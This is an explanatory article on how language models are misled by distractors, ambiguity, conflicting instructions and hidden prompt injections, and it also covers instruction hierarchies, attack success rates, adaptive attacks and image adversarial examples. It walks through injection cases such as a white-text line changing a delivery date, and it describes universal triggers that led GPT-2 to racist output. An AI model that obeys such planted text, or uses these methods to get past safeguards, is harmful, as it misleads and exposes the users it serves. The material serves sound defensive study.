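# Inputs That Mislead Language Models: Confusion, Contradictory Requirements and Hidden Instructions

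## What a language model reads and how its input can mislead it

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and produces text to follow it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further on conversations. Many of them now also work as agents, which means they can use tools to open web pages, search files and send email. Such a system relies only on its training and the text it receives, and that text can mislead it. Misleading input is text that makes a model give a wrong answer, break a rule or reveal information. The input is adversarial if someone wrote it for that purpose, but often nobody did. Earlier neural networks had a comparable weakness to deliberately altered inputs called adversarial examples, and much of the vocabulary for attacks on language models comes from research on those.

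In an invented example, a bicycle workshop has ordered brake cables, and the supplier's two-page order confirmation contains the line "Delivery: 12 March 2027". The workshop's owner asks an assistant what delivery date the supplier gives. The task is easy, and the right answer is 12 March 2027.

### From text to tokens

Before a model can process the confirmation, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units the model works with. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's customer help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an average of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token in English. Each token has a number, and the model receives the numbers.

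The list of tokens usually comes from byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, makes that pair a token, and repeats until the list is long enough. Common words become single tokens, and rare ones are split into several. *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025) gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four. Spaces and capitals also change the token, so "world" in mid-sentence is token 1917 and "World" at the start of a sentence is token 10343. Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, ran the Llama 3 tokenizer over 50,000 samples of web text and got an average of 4.75 bytes per token (an unaccented letter is one byte). They list "character-blindness" among the known drawbacks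 of such tokenizers. A model that receives "flugelhorn" as four numbers has no direct access to its ten letters.

So a person and a model can work from the same file without having the same thing in front of them. The owner looks at a page with a letterhead, large type and small type. The model gets whatever characters the software extracted, and a sentence in white type on a white background usually comes out as the same tokens as a sentence in black. (Some models also take images, and then the page may arrive as a picture.)

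### One sequence with labels

The confirmation is only part of the context, which is all the text a model has when it answers. The company that built the workshop's assistant has put standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the top. They tell the model to answer questions about orders from the supplier's documents and to write dates out in full. The owner's question follows. The model then produces a request to open the confirmation, and a program fetches the file and returns its text as a tool result. The software adds this result to the conversation as a new message and runs the model again on the longer conversation. This process repeats until the model ends its turn. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, treats each part of the conversation as a message with content and a role. The role is system, developer, user, tool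 or assistant, and the assistant role is for the model's own output.

A language model receives the messages in a conversation as one continuous text. A chat template, a formatting recipe that comes with the model, writes them out in order and separates them with control tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. The system prompt, for example, sits between a marker that opens the system's turn and one that closes it. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. According to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, a model that lacks this last marker may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying to it. The markers are conventions. The guide shows two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, that mark turns differently, and the wrong markers would make either of them perform far worse.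 The reason, according to Hugging Face's older *Templates for Chat Models*, is that language models "do not intrinsically have special handling for roles". They learn from training data what the labels are for.

The application also attaches the label, regardless of who wrote the words. If the owner pastes the confirmation into her question instead of letting the assistant fetch it, the supplier's text arrives under the label "user", in the same message as her own request. OpenAI advises developers to put such material in a block marked as untrusted, or at least in a structured format such as JSON, because otherwise it can be extremely difficult for a model to distinguish the material from the developer's instructions. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, the software shortens it, and the user may not know which parts are left.

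### Whose instructions count

A context of this kind can contain instructions from several people who have never agreed on anything. The instruction hierarchy is a rule for that situation: system instructions outrank the user's, and tool results inform but do not command. The rule goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives the general form as a strict ordering of sources,

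p₁ ≻ p₂ ≻ … ≻ pₙ,

where pᵢ ≻ pⱼ means that an instruction from pᵢ takes precedence over one from pⱼ when the two conflict. In Chu's typical deployment the order runs from the developer of the model to the operator who builds a product on it, then the user, then the environment, which includes web pages, files and tool results.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool. OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages, and "developer" means the customer who builds the product and writes what most people would call the system prompt. In the paper's example, the developer's message forbids a maths tutor from giving away the answer. The student asks for only the solution to a quadratic equation, and the correct reply starts the student off on the factoring.

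The *Model Spec* gives tool results, file attachments and quoted text no authority by default, and treats any instructions in them as information. This is stricter than ranking them last, because a model would still follow the lowest-ranked source when nothing above it conflicted. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for Claude, has the same rule, although it calls its own ordering of Anthropic, operators and users "not a strict hierarchy" and gives users some entitlements that operators cannot override. In its example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them but should take into account that they are there. In the workshop example, suppose the confirmation contained a request to recommend the supplier's new range of saddles. Under both companies' rules the assistant would have no reason to comply, even though the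 request conflicts with nothing the owner said.

People can give a document authority, though. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to build a feature normally wants it to follow the project's README file, and OpenAI's rules allow for this. Under these rules, the model should follow instructions in tool results that are clearly intended and low in risk, ignore those that are clearly unrelated to the task, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. When instructions of equal rank conflict, it should follow the one in the later message. These rules are fairly coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that current work assigns authority by a message's role label, although a single message can contain several instructions.

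### Four changes to the confirmation

Suppose now that the supplier's document changes while the owner's question stays the same.

The first version adds a sentence about the warehouse moving to its present building on 3 April 2019. This sentence is a distractor, which is material that does not help with the task and may draw the model away from it. A careful human reader ignores it and reports 12 March 2027. Mistakes are easy to score because the distractor does not change the correct answer.

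In the second version, the delivery line reads "12/03/2027", which means 12 March to a British reader and December 3 to an American one. A careful reader checks the rest of the document for clues, such as a dispatch date or the supplier's address. If those don't settle it, the reader gives the owner both dates and suggests calling the supplier. Confidently answering "12 March 2027" would then be a mistake, even if the cables did arrive that day. Developers' published rules are similar. Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when the ambiguity is genuine. OpenAI accepts either a question or a safe guess with the assumption stated, and wants agents to be more cautious when a misunderstanding could have irreversible consequences.

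In the third version, one note instructs the reader always to quote the exact day when passing on the date, and another to quote only the month, so no answer satisfies both. A careful employee of the workshop would notice that neither note comes from anyone she works for, tell the owner 12 March 2027, and perhaps mention that the supplier's notes conflict. The right response depends on where the notes appear. If one were in the system prompt and the other in the owner's message, the model should follow whichever ranks higher. If the owner had written both in a single message, neither rank nor the order of messages would help, and the model should ask her which she meant.

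The fourth version still has "Delivery: 12 March 2027" in plain view, but it also contains a hidden instruction, in white type, to give the date as 30 June. A careful human reader would report 12 March because she cannot see the instruction. A model receives it as ordinary tokens, so a fairer comparison is someone who selects the text and reads the hidden line. She would also report 12 March, and she would tell the owner that the file contains a concealed instruction, which is unusual enough to justify calling the supplier. OpenAI describes a similar case in which a user pastes in an article on productivity and wants a summary for colleagues, but the last line of the pasted text is a request to search the user's email. In the approved reply, the model summarizes the article, points out the stray request, and asks whether the user meant it.

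### Kind, result and intent

Each of the four changes is a kind of input, which is separate from what the model does in response. Any of them can lead the model to give a wrong date: 3 April 2019 from the distractor, 3 December from the ambiguous line, just "March" from the conflicting notes, or 30 June from the white type. One kind of input can also have different results. A hidden line might produce a wrong answer, a reply that breaks one of the developer's rules (a bypassed safeguard), or a message to the supplier that includes what the workshop pays competing suppliers (leaked information).

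The same misleading input can be written by accident or on purpose. Someone at the supplier most likely produced the two conflicting notes by pasting a new template over an old one. But someone who wanted to confuse the workshop's assistant could write exactly the same notes. The model would receive the same tokens, so nothing in the input would show whether the conflict was deliberate. Accidents and attacks differ in how often such documents turn up and in whether their author will try something else when the first attempt fails.

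Attacks are also named according to who is working against whom. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack a jailbreak when users themselves go against the intent of the model's designer, and a prompt injection when an outsider tries to turn the system away from what the user wants. Jailbreaks usually aim at harmful content, while prompt injections aim at a particular person's data or at actions that person never authorised. If someone planted the white line on purpose, it is a prompt injection, and an indirect one because it arrives in a document.

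### Threat models and attack success rates

Readers learn little from a report that an attack worked or failed unless they know what the attacker was able to do. A threat model describes this through the answers to three questions.

In the workshop's case, the attacker can write only the confirmation. Chu distinguishes three kinds of attacker: outsiders who can only plant content, users with legitimate but limited access, and people who can tamper with the model or its tools before anyone installs them.

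Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. At the highest level, the attacker has the model's parameters and can observe its internal calculations. At the middle level, the attacker can send inputs and see the scores the model assigns to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished text. A dishonest supplier might know even less, since the assistant's replies go to the owner.

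Success could be defined as a reply that gives 30 June, one that gives any date other than 12 March, or one that gives no date at all. The same set of replies can look like a failure under the first definition and a success under the second.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks that were judged successful, and the judging deserves attention. For n attempts with replies r₁ to rₙ,

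ASR = (1/n) · Σ J(rᵢ),

where J(rᵢ) is 1 if the judge counts the reply as a success and 0 if not. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for a phrase, or another language model. In each case it stands in, often imperfectly, for the criterion that the researchers care about. Say that someone tests the assistant on 200 confirmations with a hidden line. Thirty replies give 30 June, and another twenty mention both dates and leave the choice to the owner. The rate is 15 per cent with a strict judge and 25 per cent with a lenient one.

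The number of tries matters at least as much. Suppose the attacker makes ten attempts with each document, and a document counts as a success if any attempt works. If every attempt has an independent 15 per cent chance, the success rate rises to 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent, with no change to the assistant. If the same thirty documents succeed every time and the others never do, the rate stays at 15 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two rates can be compared when they estimate the same kind of quantity and both measure it validly. They found that comparisons of attack success rates often have the same flaw as a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one.

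Results also depend on whether the attacker can respond to the defence. A fixed test runs the same list of inputs against every system, so it is easy to run and repeat. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows what the defence is and designs inputs to overcome it. If the assistant's developer installs a filter that deletes white text, the attacks in the 200 test documents will almost never succeed, but an attacker who knows about the filter will hide the line some other way. Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks had success rates above 90 per cent against most of the 12. The attackers had generous computing resources because the aim was to find out whether a defence holds at all, not how many resources it takes to break it. The figures also can't be used to rank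 the defences, because each was tested under roughly the conditions of its original paper.

A low rate on a fixed test therefore shows that those particular inputs failed, which is weak evidence about an attacker who can try others. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the warehouse sentence and the ambiguous date, because nobody is adapting the input to mislead the model. The owner could estimate how often to expect a wrong date by running a fixed test on a fair sample of real confirmations.

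## Adversarial examples in earlier neural networks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed to make a model err, although the change should not alter the right answer. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. In 2013, researchers took photographs that a network had labelled correctly and adjusted the pixels by amounts that are hard to see. The network then labelled every altered photograph as an ostrich.

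### The definition and its bound

To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers x, with three numbers for the colour of each pixel. The picture has a correct label y. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss, L(θ, x, y). The loss is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. An attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for the change d to the input that makes the loss as large as possible:

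max L(θ, x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖∞ ≤ e.

Here ‖d‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the list, and e is the bound on it. The correct label y is the same for x and x + d. If the network labels x + d incorrectly, x + d is an adversarial example. Researchers often set e to 8/255 for small pictures, so no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Other definitions limit the total size of the change or require the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.

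Without a bound on the changes, the attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. The bound is meant to keep the label y correct without a person having to check every altered picture. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) choose the set of allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity" and leave better measures of it to future work.

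The limit e on how far each colour value may change is a rough substitute for whether people notice the change. If someone shifts a photograph one pixel to the left, many colour values along the edges of objects change by far more than 8 steps out of 255, and nobody notices. The right size for e also depends on the pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, allowed changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the handwritten digits in MNIST. They argued that this was reasonable because each pixel is basically ink or no ink and people read the altered digits without difficulty. The same limit on a photograph would be about 64 steps, which anyone would see.

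### From spam filters to image classifiers

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace research on adversarial examples to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied attacks on spam filters. They call it a misconception that the subject began with image classifiers, as many papers state. The spam filters were linear classifiers, which give each word a weight and add up the weights. Spammers misspelled the words that counted against them and added words typical of legitimate mail. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a paper from the same period, describes them adding common English words and nonsense words to messages. In 2005 spammers began to put the message inside an attached image. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and the spammers covered the images with random noise. Spammers could make visible changes as long as the message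 stayed readable enough to sell something.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) demonstrated the problem in deep networks and introduced the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a chosen wrong label, and for every picture and network they tried, they found one that was hard to see. When they instead added random noise to digits, the network still labelled about half of them correctly, even though people could hardly read them. The adversarial digits differed from the originals by roughly a sixteenth as much as the noisy ones, but the network got all of them wrong. Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples lay in improbable "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit. A year later, two of the same researchers, Goodfellow and Szegedy, published a different explanation.

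### Small changes that add up

The linear explanation starts from the kind of classifier that the spammers faced. A linear classifier multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get a score. If the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by e and lowers every input that has a negative weight by e, each of these changes moves the score in the same direction. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the total shift is

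e × m × n.

If a classifier has 1,000 inputs with weights of size 0.01, and an attacker can move each input by 0.1, changing one input shifts the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Changing all 1,000 in the directions that lower the score shifts it by 1.0. If a score above zero means "cat", a picture that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the classifier no longer labels it a cat. Random changes of the same size typically shift the score by only about 0.03 (0.001 times the square root of 1,000), because about half of them push it up and half push it down. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw with noise.

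The bound applies to each input separately, so it does not tighten as inputs are added, while the shift grows with their number. With 100,000 inputs and weights of the same size, the attacker could get the same shift of 1.0 by moving each input by only 0.001. If the larger model has smaller weights, the advantage shrinks accordingly. Padding a spam message works for the same reason. Each ordinary word lowers the score slightly, and a spammer can add many.

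Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly because their designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train. If so, a single step should be enough to fool them. The fast gradient sign method works out whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the loss, then changes the value by e in that direction. On the handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

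The success of such a crude attack was the main evidence for the explanation, and later work partly supports and partly challenges it. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that one step of this kind also flips the output of fully connected networks with random weights. But many networks are exactly linear only within separate regions, and the explanation seems to assume that a picture and its altered copy lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct check, in which the two lay in different regions and there were more bends along the attack's direction than along a random one. This is a serious problem for the strict form of the explanation, but less of a problem for the arithmetic, since a loss can bend many times as it rises and still end up high.

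### Features that mean nothing to people

The linear explanation leaves open why the weights are what they are. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the answer in the data. In their framework a feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that

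E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture:

E[min y · f(x + d)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0,

where the minimum is over the allowed changes d. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. It may be a faint pattern that really does occur more often in pictures of cats, although people never notice it. Training rewards a network for every useful feature and takes no account of whether a person would recognise it, so the network learns both sorts. An attacker then changes the non-robust ones.

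In the experiment behind this account, researchers took the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each one slightly so that an ordinary network put it in another class. They then relabelled the picture with that wrong class. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog to people was labelled "cat", although only the small change made it cat-like. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If the changes were just glitches of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful and scored about 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten classes. It scored 63.3 per cent when the wrong labels were random, compared with 95.3 per cent for a network trained normally.

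Traces of ordinary, visible features may have leaked into the random version, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that they could account for a small part of the score. A second version mostly avoids this problem. It gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible features would learn to call dogs cats and would do worse than chance on the real test. The new network still reached 43.7 per cent, which is hard to explain unless the small changes carry real information about the classes.

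Not all adversarial examples necessarily arise this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful. The proof about random networks also supports this, because such a network has not learned any features from data. The features are also not entirely meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed the label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of them. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some non-robust features are entangled with patterns that people recognise.

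A newer explanation is based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. Because they overlap, changing one feature disturbs others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that this may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They could make small artificial networks more or less robust by controlling the amount of overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes a weaker claim, that overlap is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The explanations based on superposition and non-robust features may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that a network trained to be robust drops its non-robust features and needs less overlap because it has fewer features to store.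 Gorton and Lewis say there is no consensus on the basic mechanism, and that still seems right.

### Attacks that transfer

An altered picture that fools one network often fools another, which researchers call transfer. An attacker can therefore create the picture using their own model, without access to the target. Szegedy and colleagues altered pictures of digits to fool a small network, and a second network of a different size got 20.3 per cent of them wrong. Stronger random noise caused no errors in the second network. Transfer also occurred between networks that had no training pictures in common.

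On the linear account, networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a change to the input that misleads one also misleads the others. They should also make the same mistakes, and do so more often the more linear they are. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a deep network and two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. When the deep network and a much less linear model were both wrong, they agreed 54.3 per cent of the time.

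Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer because the non-robust features are in the data, where any network can learn them. If so, pictures made for one network should easily fool other types of network that are good at learning these features. The researchers trained five types of network on the mislabelled photographs, and the original attacks most often fooled the types that had learned the most from them. Nakkiran's examples are also consistent with this explanation, since he had designed them not to transfer.

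Both accounts predict that adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate data, so transfer alone does not decide between them. They are also easier to combine than the papers' titles suggest. In a linear classifier, an input has weight because it helped to predict the label during training, and a non-robust feature can be many such inputs, each with a small weight. The linear account then describes how small changes add up, and the feature account explains why separate networks share weaknesses.

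### Training against the worst case

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on attacks against itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one formula:

min over θ of E[ max L(θ, x + d, y) over ‖d‖∞ ≤ e ].

The inner part is the attacker's problem from before, which is to find the worst allowed change to each picture given the current weights. The outer part is the developer's problem, which is to choose the weights that minimize the average loss on these altered pictures. In practice, a program attacks a batch of training pictures, adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered pictures with their original labels, and moves on to the next batch. It has to compute new attacks each time because the network keeps changing.

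Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on examples from their one-step attack, which cut its error rate on attacked digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Mądry and colleagues used an attack that takes many small steps, returning to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. Their best networks correctly classified more than 89 per cent of the digits and 46 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures under the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify untouched pictures.

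If the inner maximum is small for a picture, no allowed change can fool the network on it, whatever method the attacker uses. But nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, and an attack that finds a bad change may miss a worse one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and always ended up with a similar loss, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the attack gets close to the maximum.

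### Why many defences failed

Other defences went wrong at the same point. Most attacks use the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in each input. Suppose a developer rounds every colour value before the network sees it. A tiny change now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack fails. Pictures that fool the network still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can look for them another way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that every proposal for a defence should include an adaptive attack on the finished version.

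They also recommended that researchers judge a network by the attack that works best on each picture, rather than the attack that works best on average. For example, if one attack fools a network on half of the pictures and another fools it on the other half, the network is 50 per cent accurate against either attack alone, but has zero accuracy against someone who can use both.

Two years later most researchers knew this, but it had not helped much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single method would have worked against all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be carefully tuned to each defence. Nasr and colleagues later tested twelve defences, many of them for language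 models, with much the same result.

### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

Networks have become more robust since then, but slowly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 networks with adversarial training from a public ranking that tests them all with the same set of strong attacks. The most robust network for CIFAR-10 gets 75.28 per cent of the pictures right when each colour value may change by up to 8 steps, compared with 46 per cent in 2017, although the attacks differ. The best network still gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong under changes too small to see, and a new attack could only lower its accuracy.

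Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. The same network gets 93.6 per cent of them right, while the best ordinary network gets 99.5 per cent, so the robust network makes about thirteen times as many mistakes. Part of this gap arises because robust networks often use older architectures. When Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap fell from 12 percentage points to 7.6.

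*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a network that correctly classifies 79.7 per cent of untouched pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 62.3 per cent under attack with changes of up to 4 steps. The researchers wanted to know whether such networks also categorize pictures as people do. They generated 1,008 images, each of which one robust network put confidently in one category and a second put in another, and sixty people then chose between the two categories. The four networks used to make the images agreed with individual people between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time. The average had to be 50 per cent, because the two networks always disagreed and so exactly one of them matched each answer, but no network did clearly better than the others. A fairer test used 17 further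 robust networks that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. A network can evidently be stable within the bound and still categorize images differently from people.

These attacks also work on current systems that read both images and text. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used basic methods about ten years old to alter images so that they fooled publicly available models. They then gave the images to commercial models, whose weights they did not have. In one test, they altered photographs of eight historical events so that models would call the events fake. The success rate ranged from 37.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100 per cent for a version of Gemini 3 Pro. These figures may overstate the attack's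 success, because the photographs really had been altered, and a model that noticed this might also have answered "fake". A second test avoided this problem by using 90 images meant to make models mistake one celebrity for another. Four models failed to name the person shown in 84 to 96 per cent of cases, and named the intended other person in 22 to 54 per cent.

### From pixels to words

The definition does not carry over easily to text. A colour value can change by one step out of 255, but an attacker working with text has to replace whole tokens or add new ones, and so can't simply follow the gradient in small steps. Trying every string is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion strings of three tokens.

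The bound is even harder to apply to text. In a picture, a small enough change leaves the right answer the same. In the bicycle workshop's order confirmation, changing "12 March" to "13 March" alters one character and makes a different answer correct. Misspelling "Delivery" as "Delivrey" alters two characters and makes no difference to a person, although the model receives different tokens. The number of changed characters is therefore a poor guide to whether y is still the right answer, so somebody has to judge the meaning.

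Researchers working on text often got around this by adding words that seemed to carry no information. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) studied a system that answered questions about Wikipedia tables by choosing a sequence of operations, such as "take the first row". They measured which words in a question influenced its choices, and found that words like "not" and "same" triggered particular operations whatever the question was about. They then added harmless phrases containing these words to the questions. Adding "in not a lot of words" to the end reduced the system's accuracy from 33.5 to 10.0 per cent.

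People usually quote this work for a fall in accuracy to 3.3 per cent. That figure combines four phrases, and a question counts as answered only if the system gets it right with every one of them. The phrases "please answer" and "do you know", which lack the influential words, lowered accuracy to 27.1 per cent when combined in the same way. Two phrases give fewer chances of failure than four, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since each of the four lowered accuracy more on its own than these two did together.

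The same system also had a weakness that the standard definition doesn't cover. Asked which nation had earned the most gold medals, it chose the first row, which was correct only because the table was sorted by rank. A system for questions about pictures correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical some white bricks were, but gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were, even though the right answer had changed. Mudrakarta and colleagues contrast this with attacks on images, where models react too strongly to tiny changes. The systems they studied relied on a few words in the question and ignored others that mattered.

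This also helps explain an earlier attack by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who in 2017 added misleading sentences to paragraphs that a model had to answer questions about. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 cases, and the added sentence had fooled the model in 508 of them. The attack failed 63 per cent of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that the model relied on in the question, and 40 per cent of the time otherwise.

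Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single string that would mislead a model on any input. They used the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make the wrong answer more likely, and repeated this over batches of examples. Adding the unrelated words "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive film reviews lowered a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. The effect was largest on models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. For pairs in which the second sentence does follow, one added word lowered accuracy from 89.94 to 0.55 per cent.

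The triggers transferred too. The researchers had used two of these models to find the words and kept a third aside, and its accuracy fell at least as far. A string that they had found with the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, led it to write racist text after harmless input, and did the same to a version three times the size. (Irrelevant phrases can mislead some recent reasoning models as well.)

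It is less clear that the right answer always stayed the same. "Nobody" was one of the most effective words in the sentence task. If it is added before a second sentence such as "A man is playing music", a reader might take it for a slip, or might think the sentence now means that no man is playing music. In the reviews, Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding words that express approval or dislike. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the experiment on a small scale with triggers that read more naturally, and ended up with phrases like "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Accuracy on positive reviews fell to as little as 4 per cent, but a review that begins like that is arguably no longer positive. Their adversarial training with triggers of this kind raised accuracy under attack from 12 to only 48 per cent.

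## Confusing inputs: irrelevant, ambiguous and false material

Text can lead a model to a wrong answer without containing any instruction. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film of *The Jungle Book*?" is Sterling Holloway. If the person asking adds that the film also has a bear in it, the remark is irrelevant and doesn't change the answer. If she adds "Wasn't it Scarlett Johansson?", she gives a misleading hint, which suggests a wrong answer. Without the year, the question is ambiguous, because Johansson voiced the snake in the 2016 film and both names are correct. "Why did Scarlett Johansson turn down the part in 1967?" has a false premise, since she was born in 1984. A premise can also be missing, as in "Who voiced my favourite character?" from someone who has never named one.

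Irrelevant text is the only kind of confusing input that clearly leaves the correct answer unchanged. A hint can't change the answer to a sum, but people often give hints because they know something, and a model that ignored every hint would miss evidence. If the owner of the bicycle workshop says she thought the cables were coming on the 14th, she may have spoken to the supplier since the order confirmation arrived. When a question is ambiguous or has a faulty premise, the best reply may be a request for clarification, a correction or several answers, so test results depend on which replies the testers accept.

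Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the *Jungle Book* question as their example and define ambiguity by counting answers. The set of correct answers to a question x is

W(x) = { y : p*(y | x) > 0 },

where p* is the true distribution of answers over the possible readings of the question. The question is ambiguous if W(x) has more than one member. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, count in a similar way. They write F(P, Q) for the set of answers to a question Q that follow from the premises P. Deleting a premise Pᵢ makes a missing-premise problem if

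|F(P, Q)| = 1 but |F(P without Pᵢ, Q)| ≠ 1.

For example, a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week covers 540 metres a week. If the problem omits the length of a sprint, his weekly distance could be anything. By these definitions, ambiguous questions and missing premises overlap. In practice, they differ because a model can offer a list of readings for an ambiguous question but can't list every value a missing number could take.

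### Three sentences added to maths problems

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 on 225 maths problems with three sentences added, one at a time. The sentences were an "interesting fact" that cats sleep for most of their lives, advice to save at least 20 per cent of one's earnings, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. The researchers found them by having one model propose additions, trying these on a cheaper model, and keeping ones that also worked on R1. Like the universal triggers of 2019, the sentences do not depend on the problem they are attached to.

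R1 got 1.5 per cent of the problems wrong when nothing was added to them. When the researchers counted a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences produced a wrong answer, the rate was 4.5 per cent. That is a rise of three percentage points, or about ten wrong answers instead of three in 225 problems. The abstract describes this as an increase of more than 300 per cent, but the new rate is three times the old one, and an increase of 300 per cent would mean a rate of 6 per cent.

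The separate results are more informative. They give the error rate with each sentence as a multiple of the rate without it, for R1 and for a smaller model trained on R1's answers.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Suggested number | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

So the cat fact, which gave the paper its title, made no difference to R1. The abstract's claim that the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer does not match these results.

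The combined figure is also hard to interpret because three sentences give a model three chances to go wrong. If R1's ordinary errors were independent from one run to the next, three runs with no added sentence would produce at least one wrong answer in 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4 per cent, of cases, which is almost the whole effect. Errors probably cluster on the harder problems, so the extra chances would contribute less than this. The baseline may also partly allow for them, because it comes from ten runs per problem. The single-sentence factors avoid this problem, but they correspond to only a few additional wrong answers.

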